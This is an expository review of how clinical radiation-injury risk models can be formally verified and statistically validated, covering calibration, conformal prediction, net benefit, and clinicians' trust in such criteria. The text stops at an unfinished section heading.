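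Neural networks are harder to verify because they do not divide patients into boxes with constant scores. In a common type, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Within each pattern of active and inactive units, the network's final sum is a linear function of the inputs, but 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$. Because each unit combines several inputs, the regions where these patterns occur also have slanted edges, and the verifier cannot rule out impossible patterns just by comparing thresholds.

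Most methods therefore calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide. Suppose two units both output the patient's dose, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But a method that records only each unit's range doesn't record that the two outputs are equal, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove the criterion.

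*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 papers on formal verification published from 2020 to June 2025, selected from 916 search results. Several describe methods meant to narrow the calculated ranges or shrink the network. One method runs several approximate verifiers in parallel and keeps only the overlap of their ranges. A tool called DeepAbstract merges units that respond alike to a set of sample inputs, then verifies the smaller network.

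Much of this work concerns images, including networks that steer a vehicle from camera pictures or label every pixel in a scene. The review found limited real-world validation and continued difficulty with large models. It probably understates the work on tree ensembles, because it left out papers that did not explicitly mention formal methods or formal verification. Its date range also excludes the 2019 papers on Silas and on finding violating ranges.

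Bride and colleagues chose tree ensembles because they are easier to reason about and predict well from tabular data, sometimes better than neural networks. Most clinical radiation models use tabular data. If a team's tree ensemble and neural network perform similarly on new patients, the team therefore has a good reason to choose the tree ensemble.

### Constraints during training

A team can also try to make the model satisfy a criterion from the start. Popular gradient-boosting software has an option that, if the software works correctly, guarantees monotonicity in a chosen input, meaning the score never falls as that input rises. Devos and colleagues checked models trained with this option on a small artificial dataset and confirmed that they were monotone.

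Kumar's study shows how far such constraints go. Besides the groundwater rule and the rule about weak shaking far from a drop in the ground, he required that stronger shaking never lower the score. His fourth rule repeated the one about weak shaking for flat ground only, so any model that met the general version also met this one. He trained on 5,832 sites, tested accuracy on 1,459 others, and used the solver and the tree-by-tree shortcut to check the rules:

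| Model | Inputs constrained in training | Rules satisfied | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | None | 0 of 4 | 82.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Groundwater, distance, shaking | 1 of 4 | 69.3% |
| Sum of separate curves | None | 0 of 4 | 80.1% |
| Sum of separate curves | Shaking | 1 of 4 | 70.5% |
| Sum of separate curves | All four | 3 of 4 | 67.2% |

Constrained gradient boosting satisfied the monotonicity rule but not the other three. Several unfavourable inputs together could still make it predict sliding where those three rules forbid it. None of the 33 versions that Kumar trained both exceeded 80% accuracy and met all four rules.

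Constrained gradient boosting loses more than half of the original model's accuracy advantage over a model that always predicts "no". That baseline would be right for the roughly 58% of sites that did not slide.

However, most of this loss came from constraining the shaking, which alone lowered the accuracy of the sum of curves by 9.6 points. Constraining the other three inputs as well lowered it by only another 3.3 points and satisfied two more rules. The rule about weak shaking far from a drop covers only four of the 7,291 sites, so obeying it could hardly affect the measured accuracy. All the sites come from one earthquake, so some of the unconstrained models' extra accuracy may reflect patterns peculiar to that earthquake and would then disappear elsewhere.

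For a rule about the level of the score, correcting the output may take less work than constraining the training. Kumar suggests this as a possible extension. A clinic could report whichever is higher, the model's score or the QUANTEC risk for the same lung dose. The result would meet the bound at 20 Gy, and if the original score is monotone in dose, the corrected one is too. But the correction does not remove an existing dip. At 19 Gy the QUANTEC risk is 18.6%, so the invented model's score for a 60-year-old would still fall below 0.20. The correction also only raises scores, so it leads to more overestimates.

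Cleaning the training data is much less reliable. In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained models of an aircraft collision-avoidance system after replacing every training example that broke one of ten safety properties. The models were more than 95% accurate, but four of the ten properties still failed in at least one of them on inputs outside the training data.

Silas goes further by removing the training records that contradict a rule and then growing each tree inside a template that enforces the rule. This guarantees compliance, but removing records is dangerous in a risk model. If the rule is that every patient at 20 Gy or more must count as high risk, Silas would delete the records of all such patients who stayed well, which on the QUANTEC curve is about four in five at 20 Gy. The remaining records would make it look as if everyone at that dose is injured. The deleted patients did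 not contradict the rule medically, because a high-risk patient can still stay well.

Constraints and checks therefore work best together. Kumar recommends training a model, checking it, using the counterexamples to choose a correction, and checking it again. A monotonicity constraint is reasonable from the start when the direction of the effect is certain and the loss of accuracy is small. The final check is still necessary because his most constrained model narrowly broke the groundwater rule, which could not have been predicted from the training options.

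Each correction also changes the predicted risks. Raising one leaf of the invented model from 0.04 to 0.10 adds six percentage points to the score of every patient under 65 who receives 18 Gy or more, including those above 20 Gy whose scores broke no rule. Any earlier evidence that the model was calibrated for these patients no longer applies, and only data on their outcomes can show whether the new scores are more accurate.

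## Criteria that can only be tested on data

The monotonicity proof could not show which repair of the invented two-tree model was better, because that depends on how often patients are injured. For the same reason, no proof about a model can show that its predicted risks are correct.

Written out, the claim that a model's risks are true is:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p$$

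Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient suffers the injury and 0 otherwise, and the probability is over the patients the clinic will treat. Neither $Y$ nor that population appears in the model's code.

For criteria that can only be tested on data, Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee, $\Pr(\text{err} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$, meaning that the error rate on the cases the system will be used on is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1 - \delta$. They concede that this is weaker than a proof that no failure exists, but consider such a proof infeasible in practice. For a risk model, the team must first define an error, since a predicted risk of 20% can be right whether or not the patient falls ill.

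A clinic can set a maximum for the share of injured patients who scored below the action threshold, or for the gap between predicted and observed risk near that threshold. It can apply either limit to each group of patients separately. If the model also outputs an uncertainty margin, the clinic can limit how often the true value falls outside it.

### Ruling out rare misses

Suppose a clinic wants 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of high-risk patients. Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, so the clinic has to count misses among the patients who later suffer radiation injury. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss among $n$ injured patients would be $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. Patients who stay well do not count towards the 299, so if 15% of patients suffer the injury, the clinic needs about 2,000 patients and a model that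 misses none of the injured ones. If the model misses one, the clinic needs 473 injured patients, or about 3,150 patients in all.

The usual advice for testing a prediction model on new patients is less demanding. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. They based this on how much the measured performance of six published models varied across samples of different sizes from a large dataset. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that simulating the planned study gives more reliable sample sizes than such rules of thumb.

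Toxicity studies often don't reach even 100. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger recent studies, used 416 patients from the RTOG 0617 trial and 213 from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. All the models below missed some patients, but the last column gives the highest miss rate that would still be plausible, at 95% confidence, if a model had missed none.

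| Data | Patients | Injured | Miss rate still possible after a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, trial patients | 416 | 61 | 4.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, Mount Sinai | 213 | 36 | 8.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, second centre | 100 | 25 | 11% |
| Portocarrero-Bonifaz and colleagues, test patients | 59 | 14 | 19% |
| Sud and colleagues | 8 | 10 organs | 26% |

The last row is an extreme case. Sud and colleagues followed the heart, oesophagus and spinal cord of eight patients through three to five treatment sessions each, and their model recognised 8 of the 10 organs that showed any toxicity. They argue that measuring each patient densely is a design principle, not a statistical compromise. That may be true for finding early signs of injury, but it does not help estimate a miss rate. The 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 8 out of 10 would run from 44% to 97%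 even if the ten organs were independent, which they are not.

The models themselves also cannot meet a 1% ceiling. If the scores of injured and uninjured patients follow two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.72, which is typical of the field, would have to flag about 93% of uninjured patients to catch 99% of the injured. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 68% of uninjured patients.

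Relaxing the ceiling to 10% makes the test more feasible, since 29 injured patients are enough if the model misses none of them. However, even a model with a true sensitivity of 95% would have only a 23% chance of achieving this. A larger test can allow some misses. Chen and colleagues' two centres had a total of 62 cases of severe pneumonitis. If all 62 were available for testing, a model could miss at most two and still demonstrate a sensitivity above 90%.

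Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to setting any minimum sensitivity. They say the threshold needed to reach a sensitivity of, for example, 90% depends on the model's specificity and on how common the outcome is, so it may conflict with the threshold the clinic derived from the harms of misses and false alarms.

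A target sensitivity should not determine the threshold. The miss rate is also a poor target for developers, who can always meet it by inflating every score. It still belongs in a safety case, because the hazard is an injury for which nobody prepared, whether or not the score was accurate.

### Calibration near the action threshold

Inflated scores show up as poor calibration. The crudest check is the ratio of observed to expected injuries, where the expected number is the sum of the predicted risks. The QUANTEC formula had a ratio of roughly four in Chen and colleagues' main group.

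Two finer measures come from fitting a line to the log odds of injury in the new patients:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{1-\Pr(Y=1)} = a + b \,\log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}$$

The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high overall. Chen and colleagues' new model had an intercept of roughly −1 at the second centre, which means that its predicted odds there were nearly three times too high.

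The calibration slope is the value of $b$ when both $a$ and $b$ are fitted, and it should be 1. An overfitted model typically has a slope below 1, so its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, for instance, patients with predicted risks of 5% and 95% have actual risks of 19% and 81%.

A model can have a perfect calibration intercept and slope and still misestimate risk near 0.20, the clinic's decision threshold, because errors at other scores can offset the error there. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend always showing a calibration plot, which compares observed frequencies with predicted risks over the whole range.

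Yang and colleagues summarise calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort patients into bins by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed injury rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of patients. The error was 0.033 for the trial patients and 0.020 for the Mount Sinai patients. A model can score this well and still be badly wrong for some patients. Suppose a model is exactly right for 90% of patients, but predicts a risk of 15% for the other 10%, whose true risk is 35%. Its expected calibration error is also 0.020, and the clinic would review none of the patients who most needed it.

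A safety criterion should cover scores near the threshold. It could require that, among patients with scores from 0.15 to 0.25, the observed injury rate lies within 5 percentage points of the average score. Measuring a rate of about 20% to within 5 points takes at least some 246 patients in that range. If one patient in five has a score in the range, the test needs about 1,230 patients in total. A group of 100, such as the one at Chen and colleagues' second centre, would include about 20 such patients, giving a margin of error of about 18 points.

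### Net benefit

Net benefit combines calibration and ranking into one number that reflects the harm of each kind of mistake:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

$TP$ is the number of injured patients the model flags, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, $n$ is the number of patients, and $p_t$ is the action threshold. The clinic has decided that one miss is as bad as four false alarms, so the threshold is 0.20 and the last factor is 0.25.

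In an example with 1,000 patients, 150 suffer the injury. The model flags 105 of them and raises 170 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.105 − 0.170 × 0.25 = 0.0625, equivalent to finding 62.5 injured patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Reviewing everyone would find all 150 but cause 850 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.150 − 0.850 × 0.25 = −0.0625. Reviewing nobody has a net benefit of zero. So the model is useful here, although it misses 30% of the injured patients and most of its warnings are false alarms.

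The comparison is tougher at a lower threshold. If the clinic acts at 0.10, a false alarm counts a ninth as much as a miss, and reviewing everyone has a net benefit of about 0.056, which a model must exceed to justify its use. Van Calster and colleagues recommend computing net benefit over a range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of 5% to 40%.

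Net benefit also has the advantage over accuracy and sensitivity of being a proper measure. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if, on average, no incorrect set of predicted risks can score better than the true risks. They assessed 32 measures and found that accuracy and the other classification measures are improper at any threshold other than 0.5 or the overall rate of the outcome. A developer who tunes a model to an improper measure may improve its score by moving its predicted risks further from the true ones.

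A precise estimate still requires enough patients. In the example with 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the net benefit runs from about 0.04 to 0.08. With 100 patients and the same proportions, it would run from just below zero to 0.13, so the test could not show that the model was better than doing nothing. The formula also assumes that the clinic has set the threshold correctly.

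### Error rates by patient group

Even if a model predicts every risk correctly, its miss rates can differ between patient groups, so it may fail a criterion that protects groups by setting a maximum miss rate for each. Suppose that, among 1,000 younger patients, 900 have a true risk of 10% and 100 have a true risk of 30%, while among 1,000 older patients, 500 have a risk of 10% and 500 have a risk of 30%. A perfect model with a threshold of 20% flags everyone at 30% and nobody at 10%. It misses 90 of the 120 younger patients who fall ill (75%) and 50 of the 200 older ones (25%).

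Matching the two miss rates would mean reviewing younger patients whose risk is below the threshold or not reviewing older patients whose risk is above it. Calibration within each group is the better criterion, since the perfect model meets it. The miss rates are still worth reporting, because a high miss rate in one group may show that the model lacks an input that would distinguish between patients in that group.

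The difficulty is again the number of patients. If a group makes up 5% of a clinic's patients and a fifth of its members score near the threshold, the clinic would need about 24,600 patients to find the 246 required for the calibration check. Only 27 of the 416 trial patients whose data Yang and colleagues used had never smoked. At the average injury rate, about four of those 27 would have developed pneumonitis, which is too few for a useful test.

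A clinic is unlikely to have enough data of its own on small groups, such as patients with one lung. It can pool records with other hospitals, or withhold the score and send every plan for these patients to a doctor.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can also give each patient a measure of uncertainty that is accurate on average. It turns a model's prediction into a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. For example, a clinic with a finished model could use 99 further patients with known outcomes to produce lists with an error level of 10%, meaning that they would miss the true outcome for about one new patient in ten.

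1. The clinic gives each of the 99 patients a number for how badly the model's prediction fitted the outcome. For an injured patient it is $1 - f(x)$, and for a patient who stayed well it is $f(x)$. An injured patient with a predicted risk of 30% gets 0.70.
2. It sorts the 99 numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, since 90 is 90% of 99 + 1. Suppose that this number is 0.72.
3. For a new patient, it lists every outcome that would get a number of 0.72 or less. "Injury" is on the list if the predicted risk is at least 0.28, and "no injury" is on it if the risk is at most 0.72.

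For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, the list contains only "no injury", and for a patient at 80% it contains only "injury". At 40% it contains both, so the model cannot exclude either outcome at this error level.

The method works with any model, though with a bad one the list will often include both outcomes. It assumes only that the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. The new patient's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% probability that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the true outcome is on the list.

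This guarantee is an average over patients. If 15% of patients suffer the injury, the lists could contain the true outcome for 98% of those who stay well and only 45% of those who fall ill, and the overall figure would still be 90%. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (He, Adam and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration groups. With a particular group of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

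A clinic concerned about missed injuries can calibrate on injured patients only. With 99 of them, it would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest predicted risk, and a new injured patient would have a 90% chance of scoring at or above it. Collecting 99 injured patients takes about 660 patients at a 15% injury rate. With the same 99, the clinic could reach a 1% error level by using their lowest score as the threshold. However, that 1% holds only on average over calibration groups, and 95% confidence for the clinic's own group would require 299.

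The guarantee no longer holds after dataset shift, when new patients differ from the earlier ones in ways that affect the predictions. For example, a clinic that calibrated on patients from 2023 cannot rely on the result after changing its treatment technique.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a more local check, in which software would group similar past cases into boxes, bound the error rate in each box, and accept a decision only if the new case falls in a box with a low error bound. This would help with unusual patients, but each box needs enough cases, and the researchers leave combining the bounds into one overall guarantee to future work.

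### Conformal risk control for plan checks

He and colleagues tested these methods on a different safety task in radiotherapy. Before a hospital delivers a complex treatment plan, physicists usually run it on a measuring device and compare the measured dose with the planned one. The gamma passing rate is the percentage of measured points that agree within set tolerances, here 3% in dose and 3 mm in position. A plan fails if its rate is below 95%. A model that predicted the rate could let physicists skip the measurement for most plans, as long as it never passed a plan that would fail.

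Earlier models predicted the passing rate with an average error of about one percentage point or less. He et al. calculated that, at the 95% limit, four of these models detected only 56 to 69% of the failing plans.

Their remedy is to put an interval around each predicted rate and to skip the measurement only if the whole interval lies above 95%. Conformal risk control sets the width of the interval. It counts a loss of 1 whenever a failing plan would skip the measurement and 0 otherwise, and it chooses the smallest width for which

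$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat r + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat r$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration plans and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk. With 99 plans and $\alpha = 0.1$, at most nine may slip through. He and colleagues also applied the interval during training, with a penalty that teaches the neural network to make predictions for which a narrower interval is enough. They call this training-aware risk control.

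They had 988 plans from one machine at Johns Hopkins Hospital, 394 from June to August 2023 and 594 from September to December. Only 19 failed, 4 in the first period and 15 in the second. They repeated each experiment three times, first with random splits of the pooled plans and then with one period for training and calibration and the other for testing. The table gives the percentage of failing plans caught, followed by the percentage of good plans that could skip the measurement:

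| Method | Pooled plans | Tested on the earlier period | Tested on the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0 / 97 | 31 / 97 | 18 / 96 |
| Standard conformal prediction | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 100 / 28 | 91 / 27 | 100 / 37 |
| Training-aware risk control | 100 / 76 | 86 / 68 | 100 / 33 |

On pooled plans, the new method would save about three-quarters of the measurements. Standard conformal prediction was safe only because it sent almost every plan for measurement. But under a mild shift, to plans from the same machine a few months apart, the new method either missed failing plans or saved much less work.

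The 100% is based on very few failures. Even if all 19 had been in the test set, a model with a true miss rate of 15% could have caught every one. The 86% is puzzling because, with four failing plans, the average of three runs could be 83% or 92% but nothing in between.

The guarantee is also much weaker than it looks. The 10% limit applies to the average loss over all plans, and only 1.9% of plans fail, so a hospital that measured nothing would satisfy it. A useful limit would apply to the average loss over failing plans only. At the 10% level, this requires at least nine failing plans in the calibration set, even if none goes undetected. That was barely possible with 19 failures to share between training, calibration and testing. Applications of the method to radiation risk models should likewise average the loss over injured patients only.

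He and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small, because the planning software was introduced recently, and that performance was worse under shift. They add that their training method may lose the theoretical guarantee, although the intervals contained the true passing rate for 94% of the pooled plans. The saving in measurements also assumes that physicists trust the model completely. In practice, they may judge a plan by more than its passing rate, because the same rate can be harmless in one part of the body and serious in another.

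### A pneumonitis model that reports its uncertainty

The model that Yang and colleagues published in August 2026 estimates the risk of pneumonitis of grade 2 or higher from the planning CT scan and the three-dimensional dose. It makes each prediction many times with random parts of the neural network switched off. The average of these runs is the patient's estimated risk, and their spread measures what the researchers call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in the training data. The researchers also add a term for outcomes that no model could predict and another for wrongly graded pneumonitis.

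They then divide patients into four groups by whether the predicted risk is above 0.5 and whether the total uncertainty is in the top 30%. Patients with a confident high-risk prediction are candidates for a change of treatment, while those with an uncertain high-risk prediction need more tests and discussion. Patients with a confident low-risk prediction get standard treatment, and those with an uncertain low-risk prediction may need monitoring.

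The reported AUC is 0.86 for the trial patients and 0.89 for Mount Sinai, well above the low 0.70s usual in this field. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model missed 25 of the 61 injured trial patients and 13 of the 36 at Mount Sinai. These counts, calculated from the published percentages, cover both full cohorts, although the study describes setting aside only a fifth of each for testing. If the model was trained on the other patients, the results are too optimistic.

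The uncertainty score has a more basic problem. Let $p_k$ be the prediction in run $k$ of $K$, and $\hat p$ their average. The terms for unpredictable outcomes and for epistemic uncertainty add up to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \hat p)^2 = \hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the predicted risk $\hat p$ and, in the term for wrong grades, on two constants that are the same for everyone. Two patients with the same predicted risk therefore have the same total uncertainty, and the four groups are four bands of predicted risk. Yang and colleagues report that total uncertainty was highest near a risk of 0.5 and fell towards both extremes, but the formula makes this pattern nearly inevitable for any set of patients.

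The epistemic term on its own does carry extra information. If every run gives one patient a risk of 0.4, the epistemic term is zero. If half of the runs give another patient 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the average is also 0.4 but the epistemic term is 0.09. A clinic might well want a doctor to look at the second patient. Grouping patients by this term would come closer to the researchers' stated aim of distinguishing well-supported predictions from poorly supported ones.

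Yang and colleagues describe both cuts as illustrations, not clinical thresholds. A cut at 0.5 would imply that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. They note that the study was retrospective, that the model needs testing at more institutions, and that only prospective studies can show whether the uncertainty scores improve care. A simpler test could use existing records to check whether, among patients with similar predicted risks, the predictions are less accurate where the epistemic term is large, as they should be. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

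## How experts judge the criteria, and whether the criteria build trust

A model that meets all its criteria does no good if doctors ignore its scores, and it can do harm if they follow a wrong score without thinking. Trustworthiness means the qualities of a model that justify relying on it, such as accurate risk estimates and a score that never falls as the dose rises. Trust is people's attitude toward the model, and it can be lower or higher than those qualities justify.

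In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) distinguish declared trust (what people say), demonstrated trust (what they do) and deserved trust (whether acting on a model's advice turned out to be worth the risk). Most of the evidence from clinicians concerns declared trust.

The model in the net-benefit example flags 105 of the 150 patients who later suffer the injury and misses 45. Doctors under-rely on a model when they ignore it even though it is right. If they dismiss a third of the correct warnings, 35 patients miss out on a better plan. Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong. If doctors would have noticed 20 of the 45 missed patients on their own, but stop looking because the model gave a low score, those 20 are worse off than they would have been without the model. Anything meant to build trust should therefore increase reliance on correct scores more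 than on wrong ones.

### The argument from proof to trust

According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, people promote formal verification as a way to increase a system's trustworthiness. Strictly speaking, a proof leaves the model as it was and supplies evidence about it. Getting from that evidence to well-placed trust in a clinic takes four premises:

1. The experts in the clinic understand the criterion.
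2. They agree that it matters for patients.
3. They believe the proof or test that shows the model meets it.
4. They then rely on the model more in the cases where it is right.

In a direct test, researchers would state several criteria for a radiation risk model, ask oncologists and physicists what they think of them, and measure whether a proof changes how they use the model's scores. No such study seems to exist. Kumar came closest to the formal part of this test, but his models predict earthquake damage. The evidence on experts is all indirect and comes from surveys about AI in general, an experiment with radiologists, a study of intensive-care doctors and a pilot with people who wanted to sleep better.

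### Whether experts understand a criterion

Many clinicians know little about machine learning. *Machine learning applications in radiation oncology* (Brouwer, Dinkla and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 213 medical physicists from 202 radiotherapy centres in early 2020, and 41% rated their own expertise as "beginner" and 31% as "basic". *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from one university's hospitals, and about half had no significant experience with machine learning.

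People can understand "a higher dose must not lower the score" without knowing how a tree ensemble works. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked 15 hospital clinicians to judge 126 short rules, each describing a group of intensive-care patients by three to five measurements. The clinicians took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' average rating, the actual death rate rose from each group to the next. So clinicians can judge exact statements about patients quickly and fairly well.

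It is less clear that doctors would understand how much a criterion covers. The 15 clinicians rated groups of real patients, but a criterion describes a model's behaviour for every possible patient. A doctor could easily think a proof of monotonicity shows that the model estimates the effect of dose correctly, or overlook the condition that all else stays equal.

A clinic can check whether people understand the criterion by showing them pairs of patients. In the invented two-tree model, a 60-year-old scores 0.24 at 17 Gy and 0.18 at 19 Gy, which breaks the criterion because the score falls as the dose rises. A 70-year-old at 17 Gy scores 0.30, but comparing this patient with the 60-year-old at 19 Gy doesn't reveal a violation because their ages differ, so anyone who calls it one has misunderstood the criterion.

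### What clinicians ask of a model

Clinicians mostly say that tests on patients would make them trust a model. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists about this in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. Five stressed performance, including both high sensitivity and specificity and large, varied test sets with scans from other hospitals and makes of scanner. Four wanted justifications for the model's predictions.

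The survey by Ketabi and colleagues had similar results. Respondents judged a model's output first by the model's performance, then by its stated confidence, then by the quality of its explanations. Testing at other sites was crucial to 78% of them, and prospective testing (on new patients followed over time) was crucial to 74%. The questionnaire was about explanations and was almost entirely multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would value monotonicity or a minimum score at high doses if someone suggested them.

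In this survey, 42 of the 46 respondents called explainability a necessary precondition of trust. Yet most of them also thought that a model without explanations could still have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as a radiologist. Respondents may have meant both answers, but if good performance can replace explainability, then explainability is more of a strong preference than a precondition. A single survey answer about "trust" may not reliably predict what doctors will do.

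How much a criterion matters to clinicians also depends on the harm it addresses. *Perspectives on artificial intelligence-generated chronic disease risk predictions in early breast cancer* (Carstensen, Irankunda and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 96 radiation oncologists, most of them European, about models that would use the planning CT scan to predict chronic diseases. Of these oncologists, 98% considered a prediction of heart and vessel disease relevant to their patients, and 92% thought it would be useful in daily practice. The figures for chronic obstructive lung disease were 62% and 58%. The survey did not ask about trust or safety, and oncologists who like AI were probably more likely to answer it. Still, the gap suggests that a team should ask whether clinicians care about a harm before spending weeks formalising a criterion for it.

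Jia and colleagues argue that machine learning is most valuable in complex tasks for which clinicians have no agreed rules, and that clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on a rule. They cite evidence that a clinician may lack confidence in a rule even if it was right for every test case.

This is a good objection to criteria that try to define the correct score, but a weaker one to criteria that only exclude indefensible scores. Two oncologists who disagree about whether a patient's risk is 25% or 40% can still agree that 3% would be absurd.

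### Expert-augmented machine learning

Asking clinicians to approve a list of criteria only uncovers the problems that someone has already thought of. Gennatas and colleagues developed a method, expert-augmented machine learning, that works in the other direction. It takes rules from the model, asks clinicians what they would expect, and treats a large disagreement as a sign that something is wrong. It has four steps:

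1. The researchers train a tree ensemble on patient records and turn each path through a tree into a rule, such as "age 73 or under and a responsiveness score of 13 or less out of 15". A second model keeps only the rules that help to predict death. From 24,508 intensive-care cases with 17 inputs, this produced the 126 rules.
2. Clinicians rate the patients described by each rule on a five-point scale, from much lower to much higher risk than the average patient. They do not see the actual death rates.
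3. The researchers rank the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, by the actual death rate and by the clinicians' average rating, and subtract:

$$\Delta\text{Rank} = \text{Rank}_{\text{data}} - \text{Rank}_{\text{clinicians}}$$

4. They investigate the rules with the largest gaps and then remove those rules from the model or reduce their weight.

The largest gap in which clinicians expected more deaths was −49, meaning that they ranked the rule 49 places higher than it ranked in the data. Several gaps of this kind involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. One of them led the researchers to a coding error in which patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness cannot be assessed, had been given the lowest possible score. The clinicians were right to link a low score with a higher risk of death, but low scores in this database often reflected only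 the breathing tube. Patients with a tube had a death rate of 19%, compared with 28% for patients without one who had a low score.

Gaps in the other direction revealed a missing variable. A high ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air is a good sign, so the clinicians expected few deaths among patients who had one. But the ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled in the average, 332.6. The rules applied just above that value, so they selected patients whose ratio had actually been measured, and most of those patients had a breathing tube. Above a ratio of about 337, the death rate was 13% for patients with a tube and 4.6% for those without. The oxygen ratio was acting as a proxy for having a tube, which was not among the model's inputs.

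A proof would be a poor way to find such faults, because a model can satisfy a criterion about an input whose recorded values are wrong. But a disagreement between the clinicians and the data doesn't show which is wrong. The clinicians underrated high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood, both known signs of danger, and there the data were probably right. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that the clinicians also overrated the risk of being over 80 when the patient's other measurements were good. However, intensive-care units may admit only the fitter patients of that age, in which case old age could be more dangerous than these records suggest.

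The same approach should work for radiation risk models. In the invented clinic where doctors gave frail patients lower doses, the records showed fewer injuries at the higher dose. Oncologists would probably expect the opposite, and someone investigating the discrepancy might discover that the model had no information on frailty.

Removing the rules that clinicians disputed made the model's predictions worse on held-out patients from the original records, because a misleading pattern still helps prediction when the test data share it. It made predictions better on later patients, treated from 2008 to 2012, and on the original patients after the database's managers had recoded their data. Removing more rules, to leave only the 53 with the closest agreement, made predictions worse again. On the recoded data, a model without the disputed rules reached its best performance with about 400 training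 patients, compared with about 800 for a model with all the rules.

That is encouraging for radiotherapy, where datasets are small and techniques change. But the result comes from one hospital, and the benefit disappeared when training and test data both came from the newer records. A team also needs separate data to decide how much weight to give the clinicians. If it uses a random part of the training data for this, the best weight will usually come out as zero.

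### When experts disagree, or agree and are wrong

The 15 clinicians also disagreed with each other. The general form of the method takes this into account by penalising each rule in proportion to

$$\frac{|\Delta\text{Rank}|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for that rule. Suppose that two rules are both 40 places from where the data put them, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for one and 1 point for the other. Their penalties are 80 and 40, so the model discounts the first rule more heavily, because the clinicians were more united against it. In the gentler version that Gennatas and colleagues also tried, the spread of opinion can change the extra penalty by at most a fifth.

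Averaging the ratings loses information. If half the clinicians think a group has a much lower risk than average and half think it has a much higher one, the average rating is "no effect", which none of them believes. The survey of 46 respondents by Ketabi and colleagues found differences between senior radiologists and trainees that an average would hide. Of the radiologists with more than ten years' experience (about 14 people), 86% wanted a model to explain itself in standard radiological scoring systems, while none of the 20 trainees chose that option. Bias in the training data worried 86% of the senior group and 45% of the trainees.

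The team should find out why experts disagree, because each cause needs a different remedy. If they read "mean lung dose" differently, the team should rewrite the criterion. If they disagree about how often an injury happens, patient data may settle it. If one expert worries more about a missed injury and another about a weakened treatment, neither is mistaken, and the clinic may need more than one threshold.

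A shared mistake is more dangerous because the formula favors agreement. If all 15 clinicians overrated the risk of old age to the same degree, $s$ would be small and the method would suppress the rules that could have corrected them. In radiotherapy, a panel might unanimously accept that the risk of pneumonitis reaches one in five at a mean lung dose of about 20 Gy, because QUANTEC published that figure. Discussion within the panel would not have revealed that Chen and colleagues' patients had a rate of 31% at half that dose.

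All 15 of these clinicians worked at the same university, so choosing experts from several hospitals would help somewhat. Asking for their ratings before they see the data, as Gennatas and colleagues did, also helps, because the data then can't influence their answers. But only outcomes from patients outside the experts' own experience can reveal a mistake they all share.

### Whether experts believe the check

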